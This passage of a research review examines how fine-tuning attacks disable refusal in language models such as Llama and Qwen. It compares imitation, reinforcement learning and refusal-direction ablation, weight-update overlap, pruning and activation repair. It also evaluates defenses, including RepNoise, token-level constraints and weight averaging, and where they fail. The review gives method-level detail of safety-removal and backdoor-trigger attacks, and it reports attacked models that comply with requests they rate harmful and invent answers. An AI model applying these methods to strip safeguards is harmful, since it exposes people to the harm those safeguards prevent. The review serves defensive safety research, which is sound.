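| Altered and ordinary requests | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Altered requests and first harmful dataset | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary requests and first harmful dataset | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Altered requests and second harmful dataset | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary requests and second harmful dataset | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| The two harmful datasets | 0.26 | 0.28 |

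Across the full matrices, training on the altered requests is only slightly more similar to harmful training than ordinary training is. The evidence for a shared change therefore comes from the selected weights, where the gap is wider. There, the similarity to training on one harmful dataset is 0.13 for the altered requests and 0.04 for ordinary training. For the other harmful dataset, the figures are 0.23 and 0.20.

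The selection limits what this can show, because choosing the weights where two updates differ most necessarily makes those updates look unlike each other. In the toy example, the selection would keep only the third weight. The updates from ordinary and refused harmless data would then be exact opposites, although their overall cosine is 0.78. The updates from refused harmless and harmful data would be identical, although their overall cosine is 0.11.

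The researchers didn't use the harmful updates to choose the weights, so the selection doesn't directly favor a resemblance to them. But on the selected weights, the altered requests' cosine similarity to harmful data falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.23 and from 0.14 to 0.13. The gap between altered requests and ordinary data widens only because the cosines for ordinary data fall further.

One can estimate the result without any selection. Let $a$ be the update from the altered requests, $b$ the one from ordinary requests and $h$ a harmful one. If $a$ and $b$ are equally long, the difference between them has this cosine with the harmful update:

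$$\cos(a-b,\,h) = \frac{\cos(a,h)-\cos(b,h)}{\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}}$$

The published figures give about $0.03/0.87 \approx 0.03$ for one harmful dataset and $0.01$ for the other, so almost everything that distinguishes the altered requests from ordinary data is unrelated to the harmful updates. This is very weak evidence for a shared route, but it doesn't refute one, since the part of an update that disables refusal may be tiny.

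### Drift toward a harmful direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a separate study, followed the weights throughout benign fine-tuning. They first trained a model on harmful data and recorded the direction $v$ in which its weights moved. Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far the weights had moved along $v$ at each step $t$:

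$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)^{\top}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

When Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat were fine-tuned on either Dolly or Alpaca, $p$ rose throughout training as safety fell. Movement along a direction taken from safety training stayed near zero. Most of Qwen's drift came before most of its loss of safety. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while $p$ rose to 6, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. This resembles the delayed collapse that Springer and colleagues predicted.

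The projection onto the harmful direction can rise just because the update gets longer. An update with a constant cosine of 0.1 to the harmful direction has a projection of 1 when its length is 10 and of 6 when its length is 60. The harmful direction and the benign updates also both came from training on example answers, while the safety direction came from training on preferences between answers. The benign updates might therefore move along the harmful direction just because they share a training method. Measuring how far they move along a direction from training on example refusals would test this.

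The researchers' ranking of individual examples is better evidence. They scored each example by how much more its update pointed toward the harmful direction than toward the safety direction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores gave an attack success rate of 79.8%, compared with 4.7% for the 1,000 with the lowest. The loss of safety evidently has something to do with what harmless and harmful updates have in common. He et al. had reached a similar conclusion from gradients in 2024.

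Updates can overlap for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the main directions of several updates in five Llama and Qwen models, using the subspace overlap $\phi$ defined earlier. Updates from harmful data overlapped more with updates from math problems than with those from the original alignment training. If the weights had a separate region for safety, we would expect the most overlap between updates that install safety and updates that remove it. Ponkshe and colleagues think the shared directions are the ones along which a model learns most easily. Any comparison of attacks by their updates therefore needs a harmless task, such as math, as a baseline.

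### A small set of weights for harmful answers

A different kind of sharing concerns what happens after refusal has failed. The model then has to write the harmful answer, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that this depends on. They collected harmful answers from versions of each model with refusal disabled, then scored every weight $w$ by

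$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss on those answers, which is higher when the model is less likely to write them. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores, left out those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This pruning removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights.

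The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and started each model's answer with compliant words, which normally gets past refusal. On a validation set, pruning could reduce the harmfulness of the answers by 92% to 96% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. Removing randomly chosen weights of similar number and size had essentially no effect. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech.

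However, pruning did not fully remove the models' ability to produce harmful answers. On separate harmful requests, with refusal disabled and a compliant opening supplied, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% and Qwen-14B's from 69% to 65%, and the largest losses were in following instructions. The models also became more cautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%, while Qwen-14B usually apologized and then answered. When asked, Llama still identified harmful requests as harmful, but it also labeled 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved, which overstates the result given this rise in false alarms.

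A follow-up experiment suggests that refusing and writing harmful answers are organized differently. Pruning the relevant weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. In Llama these were layers 11 to 15, where Lee and colleagues found that a clean activation becomes sufficient for refusal. Pruning the weights for harmful answers had to cover half of Llama's layers to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models no half was enough.

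### Pruning before benign fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, then gave them harmful requests without any further attack.

| Model | Harmfulness, unpruned | Harmfulness, pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% |

So the weights identified from harmful answers also matter when harmless data caused the loss of safety. The benefit varies widely, and for the largest model it isn't much bigger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.042).

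Some of the reduction may also come from refusal rather than a weaker ability to write harmful answers. Pruned models refuse more, and some of that extra refusal could have survived the fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their main tests by also disabling refusal, but they didn't do so here.

### One way to write harmful text, several ways to stop refusing

Suppose pruning worked equally well after every attack. It still wouldn't follow that the attacks disable refusal by the same route, because the weights in question do their work after refusal has failed. Let $g$ be the harmfulness of the answer that a model gives when it doesn't refuse:

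$$\text{harm} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G > 0 \\ g & \text{if } G \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the earlier toy example, one attacked model has a lower $a$ and the other has a higher $c$, but both answer harmful requests with harmfulness $g$. If pruning lowers $g$ from 1 to 0.1, it removes 90% of the harm in each model, even though their faults are different. Both models would still fail to refuse.

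The pruning study is therefore compatible with distinct routes such as those that Leong and colleagues proposed for Llama-2.

Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 explicitly harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers looked like harmful help but had no useful content. In Llama, by contrast, fine-tuning on thousands of harmless Dolly examples left the harmfulness score at 0.036. Apparently, harmful examples can teach a model to produce harmful content as well as to stop refusing, while harmless examples mainly teach it to stop refusing.

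This might also explain why training on the altered harmless requests in *Safety Offset Learning* almost eliminated refusal phrases but led to answers that were far less harmful than those from training on harmful data. Another possible reason is the style of the harmless training answers. Comparing the two kinds of data on a pruned model, once both have removed the same share of refusals, would help separate these explanations.

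## Equal harmfulness from imitation, reinforcement learning and direct editing

Most of the experiments so far compare kinds of training data, but *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares methods of attack. It uses three methods to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and finds that the resulting models are about equally harmful but differ a great deal internally. Some of these differences probably reflect separate routes, but others may only reflect how much damage the training did. Comparisons between datasets can also mistake differences in damage for separate routes.

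### Three methods with nearly the same score

Imitation is the explicit harmful attack of the earlier sections, in which the model learns to reproduce prewritten harmful answers. Reinforcement learning needs no such answers. The model writes several responses to each harmful request, a judge model scores how fully each one complies, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Direct editing involves no training. It estimates the refusal direction $\hat r$ and removes it from weight matrices that write to the residual stream:

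$$W' = (I - \hat r\hat r^{\top})\,W$$

After the edit, those matrices can't write anything along $\hat r$.

Imitation and reinforcement learning used harmful requests from the same source, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain the differences between them. GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and all three methods scored close to the maximum in both Qwen and Llama. In one test, the reinforcement-trained models averaged 5.0, while the imitation-trained Qwen and Llama averaged 4.8 and 4.9.

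For Llama, the three attacks were equally harmful on the main benchmarks but not on harmful requests in general. On a second pool of harmful prompts, the imitation-trained model complied 46% of the time, compared with 78% after direct editing and 81% after reinforcement learning. In Qwen, the three rates were closer, between 67% and 74%.

### Imitation damaged much more than refusal

Kabir and Tiganj also tested abilities unrelated to safety. The table shows scores in percent.

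| Model and test | Aligned | Direct editing | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grade-school math | 83.8 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, programming | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 68.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama, grade-school math | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama, programming | 68.3 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama, following instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

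Direct editing and reinforcement learning barely changed these scores, although reinforcement learning lowered Llama's score on a test of truthfulness by ten points. After imitation, Llama could no longer solve simple math problems or write a working program. This makes all its other results hard to interpret, because a model that has lost these abilities may fail a test of harm recognition for reasons unrelated to safety.

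### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

To test harm recognition, Kabir and Tiganj had each model assess harmful requests instead of answering them. They asked how clearly the request violates policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. The models chose from lettered options, each standing for a point on a scale, and Kabir and Tiganj calculated the score from the probabilities the models gave to the letters.

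The reinforcement-trained models rated harmful requests about as severely as the aligned models did, while the imitation-trained models rated them far less severely. After direct editing, Llama's ratings stayed close to the aligned model's, while Qwen's fell, but less than after imitation training. A model can evidently comply with a request that it would rate as harmful if asked. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

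The collapse after imitation is harder to interpret because the model may have lost the ability to use the scale, which requires connecting letters to numbers and numbers to degrees of harm. A model without that ability might spread its probability evenly over a ten-point scale. Its average rating would then be 5.5 for any request, which would look like a large loss of harm recognition. Asking the models to rate something neutral on the same scale, such as the length of a request, would show whether they could still use it.

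The high ratings after reinforcement learning need a control too, because the published test covers only harmful requests, and a model that rated everything as dangerous would score just as well. The models are also unreliable when asked about themselves. Even the aligned Llama described itself as more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model's harmfulness judgments intact. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, used it to remove refusals from Gemma3-12B, then had the model rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. Part of the fall could be an artifact, because their formula weights each digit by its probability without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If the attacked model put a quarter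 of its probability on tokens other than digits, its average would fall from 7.97 to 5.98 even if its judgments hadn't changed. The result is still a reason not to assume that every reinforcement-learning attack preserves harm recognition.

### Asking the model to reflect on safety

If the reinforcement-trained models still recognize harm, a reminder might make them act on that recognition. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether an answer would enable harm. The table shows the average harmfulness score without and with this instruction.

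| Attack | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Imitation | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

They conclude that reflection works much better after reinforcement learning and that its effect after imitation is "negligible". This fits Qwen but not Llama, where reflection lowered the score by 2.4 points after imitation and by 2.3 after reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained Llama responded to the instruction even though its harm ratings had collapsed, so its results don't support the claim that imitation-trained models fail to respond because they have lost their awareness of harm.

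Poor instruction-following, rather than a change in safety, could also explain Qwen's result. The reflection prompt is an instruction, and after imitation Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. But Llama's score was just as low and its harmfulness still fell, so poor instruction-following can't fully explain Qwen's result. Perhaps the longer prompt made the damaged Llama incoherent, and the judge gave the incoherent answers low harmfulness scores. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

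General damage can also make a model seem less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Researchers who compare a damaged model with an intact one therefore have to check that the answers make sense before interpreting their safety scores.

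Another observation fits poorly with the claim that imitation removes awareness of harm. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in five models, including the same Qwen and Llama. The imitation-trained models often warned that the requested act was illegal or dangerous, while the reinforcement-trained models gave no warnings. The warnings could be a habit copied from the training answers, so they are weak evidence that the model judged the request harmful. But their absence after reinforcement learning shows that a model may answer without warnings even when it can still judge harm if asked.

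### What similar activations can show

Kabir and Tiganj next compared the attacked models' activations with those of the aligned models, layer by layer. One of their two measures was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two models arrange the same prompts in the same pattern. Let each row of $X$ be one prompt's activation in the aligned model and each row of $Y$ the same prompt's activation in the attacked model, after subtracting each model's average activation. Then

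$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

which is 1 when the patterns are identical up to rotation and overall size. The other measure, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between pairs of prompts in the two models.

By both measures, the reinforcement-trained models stayed closest to the aligned ones and diverged mainly in later layers. The imitation-trained models diverged most, throughout the network. The directly edited Qwen model resembled the reinforcement-trained one until the deeper layers, while the directly edited Llama model began to diverge much earlier.

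These measures count every change in the activations, whether or not it affects refusal. Since imitation ruined Llama's math and programming, Llama's activations would have changed a lot even if it had kept refusing. CKA can also miss changes that do affect refusal, because it subtracts the average activation. If an attack adds the same vector to every prompt's activation, CKA stays at exactly 1, even if the model now complies with everything. CKA would therefore miss a constant compliant-persona vector, which is one possible account of the identity-shifting attack. The distance comparison could detect such a vector because it used cosine distances, which depend on where the activations lie relative to zero.

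Similarity is also a poor predictor of other effects of training. In a small image-classification experiment in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), the amount a network's activations changed explained 52% to 55% of the variation in how much it forgot, while a measure of change in its outputs explained 96%.

Kabir and Tiganj used the same measures on models they had trained by reinforcement learning, each on a single category of harm, such as privacy violations or violence. These models complied across 16 categories, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6, and only the privacy-trained model was a clear exception. Their activations resembled one another more than they resembled the aligned model's. This suggests that the topic of the harmful data makes little difference when the training method is the same. But models with the same starting point and training method might resemble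 one another anyway, and the comparison lacks a baseline trained by reinforcement learning on a harmless task.

### Restoring the refusal direction

A repair experiment is a more direct test of the route, because it changes one specific thing and records whether refusals come back. Kabir and Tiganj ran the aligned and attacked models on the same harmful prompt and measured how far each activation extended along the aligned model's refusal direction $v$. They then moved the attacked model's activation $h$ toward the aligned value along that direction alone:

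$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha_{\text{attacked}})\,v$$

Here $\alpha = h^{\top}v$ is the component along $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair. At $\lambda = 1$ the component returns to its aligned value, and above 1 it overshoots. The experiments tested different layers and values of $\lambda$, with random directions as a control.

In both Qwen and Llama, the repair worked well after direct editing, partly after reinforcement learning and not at all after imitation. A model's overall similarity to the aligned model evidently doesn't determine how easily its refusals return. The directly edited Llama diverged from the aligned model earlier than the reinforcement-trained one did, yet it was much easier to repair.

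The repair was almost guaranteed to work after direct editing because it put back what the edit had removed, though this is still a useful check that the method can work. The result for reinforcement learning is more informative, because those models had kept much of the original gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. Suppose a harmful prompt's component along this direction is 8 in the aligned model, 0 after direct editing and 6 after reinforcement learning. A full repair adds 8 to the edited model but only 2 to the reinforcement-trained one. If the reinforcement-trained model still complies once its component is back at 8, a missing refusal signal can't be its main fault. Something else must be outweighing the signal or preventing later layers from using it. Similarly, the identity-shifted Llama-2 complied even though a probe could still detect the harm signal.

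Another possible explanation for the partial success is that a strong enough push toward refusal makes almost any working model refuse, whatever has gone wrong in it. Kabir and Tiganj report the best result over all the strengths they tried, some of which overshoot the aligned value. They don't report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, as Lee and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B often did after the same kind of repair.

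That model had also learned to imitate harmful answers, though with LoRA, and it regained nearly all its refusals of harmful requests, so repair doesn't always fail after imitation training. The imitation-trained models that Kabir and Tiganj tested may have been impossible to repair because they were damaged more generally. If the later layers no longer work properly, a correct signal from earlier layers won't produce a refusal.

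### Models that accept every request

Another test distinguishes the methods without using harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models about things that don't exist and counted how often they made up an answer instead of saying that the things don't exist. The last column shows the result after further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for admitting what it couldn't do.

| Model | Aligned | Direct editing | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | With further training |
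|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 60.8% | 75.5% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama | 16.0% | 12.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |

In Llama, direct editing removed refusals of harmful requests without making the model accept false premises, while imitation and reinforcement learning both made it accept nearly everything. In the toy margin $G = ah - c$, direct editing looks like a fall in $a$, the strength with which harm drives refusal. Reinforcement learning looks more like a rise in $c$, the general tendency to comply. The imitation-trained models might also fit that second description, but many of their answers were confused, so damage to the models could also explain their scores.

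The further training made the reinforcement-trained Llama more honest about nonexistent things than the aligned model, but its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. This shows that $c$ isn't a single quantity, since a model can relearn to decline questions about nonexistent things without relearning to decline harmful requests. An attacker could therefore train away the invented answers, so testing only for them would be a bad way to detect an attack.

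### How much comes from the training settings

Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate a hundred times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, and the number of updates also differed. They acknowledge that these differences may account for some of the damage. When they stopped imitation training early, the models were clearly less compliant than the reinforcement-trained ones, but continuing it damaged the models further. They also trained each model only once, so the results don't show how much would change with another random seed.

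With gentler settings, imitation does less harm to other abilities. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for imitation and still reached harmfulness scores of 4.6 to 4.9 in the same two models. Average accuracy on three tests of general ability fell from 81.0% to 67.4% in Llama and hardly changed in Qwen. Llama's drop isn't a collapse, although these tests differ from those in the table above. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA until it stopped refusing, and its prediction loss on general text rose only from 2.348 to 2.382. Removing the refusal direction instead raised it to 2.362.

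Reinforcement learning can also ruin a model. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold in reinforcement learning on Llama-3-8B, accuracy at the end of training was 54.9% instead of 80.9%, and a tenfold increase reduced it to zero. How much more damage one method does than another therefore depends partly on the settings.

Some of the contrast may still be real. *Bait* (2026) reports that several groups have independently found that harmful reinforcement learning breaks safety more thoroughly than imitation while preserving a model's abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models on harmless tasks with different settings, and found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than imitation even when both did equally well on the new task. They explain that reinforcement learning learns from answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to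 find a solution close to the original model, while imitation can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have written.

What predicted forgetting was the distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the answers of a reinforcement-trained one, the imitating model forgot no more than the reinforcement-trained one had, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm. Likewise, the effects of harmful imitation and harmful reinforcement learning may also differ partly because of their data, even though the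 requests came from the same source.

The effect of the method also varies between models. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to train four models on the same set of harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on general tests fell from 76.4 to 67.7 with LoRA but was 77.1 with a method that trains on preferences between answers. Gemma-2-9B resisted every method except the preference-based one. Researchers who used only LoRA would have concluded that this dataset couldn't break Gemma's safety.

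### What this means for comparing datasets

The three methods left models with similar harmfulness scores but very different activations, judgments and responses to repair. Much of the difference could have come from one model having been trained too hard, although the same results from three datasets would have looked like strong evidence that each dataset breaks safety through its own internal route.

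Using the same learning rate for every dataset doesn't solve the problem. Short, predictable answers produce different updates from long, unfamiliar ones, so the same settings can change one model far more than another. The amount of training can also change the direction of the result. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, harmfulness mostly rose early in training and then fell, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended close to where they had started. Comparing one dataset early in training with another at the end could therefore show a difference that would disappear if both were measured at the same stage.

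This concern applies more to Guo and colleagues' study of benign fine-tuning than to Leong and colleagues' comparison of two attacked Llama-2 models. The Llama that Guo and colleagues studied had also lost much of its general knowledge, so some of the internal changes they found may have little to do with refusal. Leong and colleagues found that the explicit and identity-shifting attacks moved the activations of harmless prompts by about the same distance, which suggests that neither attack disrupted the model much more than the other. But they didn't measure general ability, so the match is only approximate.

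### Separating the data from the training

A better comparison would start every attack from the same aligned model and let each change the same weights. Researchers would train on explicitly harmful, identity-shifting and ordinary harmless data at several learning rates, saving checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would measure harmfulness, general ability, the distance $D$ on one fixed set of prompts, and internal quantities such as probe accuracy and the response to repair.

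They could then plot each internal quantity against $D$. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.70 after the explicit attack, at a distance of 2.0, and 0.95 after the identity-shifting attack, at a distance of 0.5. If further identity-shifting training takes the distance to 2.0 and the AUROC to 0.70, the two datasets lie on one curve and the original difference was due only to distance. If the AUROC stays at 0.95, the choice of dataset probably matters. Comparing checkpoints with moderate harmfulness would also avoid the ceiling that complicated the Llama-2 comparison.

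Two further controls would help to identify the cause. The first is a model trained on a harmless task such as math, the same baseline used in comparisons of weight updates, but here trained until it has moved as far from the original model as the attacked models have. The second is to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones in each test of harm recognition or repair.

Each combination would also need several random seeds and more than one starting model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the same safety training twice on each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models, with a different seed each time. The seed accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the models answered harmful jailbreak prompts, and differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for another 32%. The study tested jailbreak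 prompts rather than harmful fine-tuning, but it suggests that one Qwen and one Llama may not be representative of their families.

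## Whether a defense against one attack works against the others

If two attacks disable refusal through the same internal route, a defense that blocks this route should stop both. Researchers have tested only a few defenses on more than one of the three attacks. Some of these defenses protect against several attacks, but mostly by restricting something any attack has to change, such as the first words of the answer. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the attacks differ in strength and in how closely their data resembles what the defenders prepared for.

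### Removing knowledge of harmful answers

According to *Representation Noising*, harmful fine-tuning teaches a model little that is new and mostly recovers knowledge that safety training left in place. Rosati and colleagues therefore built RepNoise, which trains the model to lose this knowledge before its developer releases it. The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

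The first term is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The noise term measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random noise at each layer. The last term is the prediction loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training makes those answers less likely. Without the noise term, training mainly changed the last layers, and the protection failed against stronger attacks.

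Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 explicitly harmful examples and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 in the undefended model, but only to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the model defended with RepNoise. After the strongest attack, GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of the undefended model's answers at 4.27 out of 5 and the defended model's at 1.81.

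RepNoise did much worse against the other two attacks. Identity-shifting data raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. Alpaca raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 1.68 and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RepNoise defends against both. To compare the three results, we can calculate how much of the damage the defense prevented:

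$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in harmfulness with the defense}}{\text{rise in harmfulness without it}}$$

This gives 25% for the identity-shifting attack and −47% for Alpaca, where the defended model lost more safety than the undefended one. It gives about 80% for the explicit attack, if the defended and undefended models started from the same score. The tests on harmless data apparently used an earlier version of RepNoise, which may explain some of the contrast.

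If RepNoise had removed the model's knowledge of harmful answers, we would expect the reverse order, because explicitly harmful data can restore that knowledge, while identity-shifting and ordinary harmless data contain no harmful answers and can't. Pruning comes closer to this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, its protection survived benign fine-tuning but not training on harmful examples.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this argument against RepNoise. They fine-tuned the published RepNoise model on either 100 identity-shifting examples or 100 harmless Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected as especially damaging. The model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, though neither dataset could have taught it the answers. They concluded that RepNoise probably hadn't removed the harmful information.

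Rosati and colleagues have some evidence of removal. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless text less accurately in the defended model than in the original, and fine-tuning on harmful data didn't restore the lost accuracy. But a probe only tests whether the activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and a model could lose part of that distinction and still contain the information needed to write a harmful answer.

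RepNoise can fail against unfamiliar data even when the kind of attack stays the same, so its weak result on identity-shifting data may not mean that the persona bypasses whatever RepNoise blocks. It failed just as badly against explicit harmful data from an unfamiliar source. The harmfulness score was 0.06 after fine-tuning on 100 examples from the dataset used to build the defense, but 0.74 after 100 examples from another set of harmful questions. When Rosati and colleagues added other questions from that second set to the defense training and repeated the attack, the score fell to 0.01.

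Even the good results on familiar data depend partly on luck. The original tests presented the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst run at the two higher learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The attack succeeded more consistently when they replaced the original code with a widely used training program. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that the random seed can determine whether the defense holds.

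### Holding the first words in place

The defense that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 targets the output instead of the model's knowledge. It assumes that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning removes refusals by changing them back. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful examples, its token probabilities did move furthest from the aligned model's at the start of the answer. Their defense replaces the usual fine-tuning loss with

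$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the training answer's token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the loss resists change at that position. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by

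$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At the start of fine-tuning, $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so training proceeds normally. Suppose training then makes a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model. For the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t = 2$, the weight falls to $2/101$, or about 0.02, and learning at that position nearly stops. The first token uses $\beta_t = 0.5$. After the fifth token, $\beta_t = 0.1$ and the weight is still 0.89, so the model can learn the rest of the answer almost freely.

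These attack success rates are averages over three runs, with ordinary fine-tuning on the left of each arrow and the constraint on the right. The backdoor attack trains the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger, and its row gives the rate with the trigger present.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
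| Identity-shifting | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |

The constraint worked against every attack and, in Llama-2, against the damage to safety from fine-tuning on summaries and database queries. Gemma's results on harmless tasks don't show whether the constraint helps, because those tasks hardly weakened its refusals. The models still learned most of each task. The largest loss was in math, where Llama-2's accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

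This is the clearest case of one defense working against all three kinds of data, but it works by limiting changes to the model's opening words, which these attacks all alter whatever their internal route. Kazdan and colleagues later found fine-tuning attacks that don't depend on the opening words, so the defense doesn't protect against every attack.

In the same 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues tested another defense, with more uneven results. They trained Llama-2 to return to refusing even after its answer had begun with harmful text. This model lost less safety than the original after benign fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data could still break its safety. Explicitly harmful data is also the stronger attack, so this difference doesn't show that the two attacks work through different internal routes.

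### Limiting how far the weights move

A defense doesn't have to make any assumption about where the model stores refusal. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that harmless data damages safety mainly because training moves the weights too far or too abruptly. They keep a running average of the weights during fine-tuning:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

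In Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaging lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 2.7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, from 18.5% to 3.1% after Alpaca, and from 45.8% to zero after identity-shifting data. Better training settings without averaging lowered the rates to 4.6%, 8.1% and zero, respectively. The experiments didn't include explicitly harmful data.

The zeros for identity-shifting data may mean that the model never learned the persona. Kim and colleagues don't report whether the model still took on the persona when the defense kept it refusing. If it didn't, the defense worked by keeping the model from learning the attack data at all. That would be useful to a company that controls the training, but it wouldn't show how the persona affects refusal.

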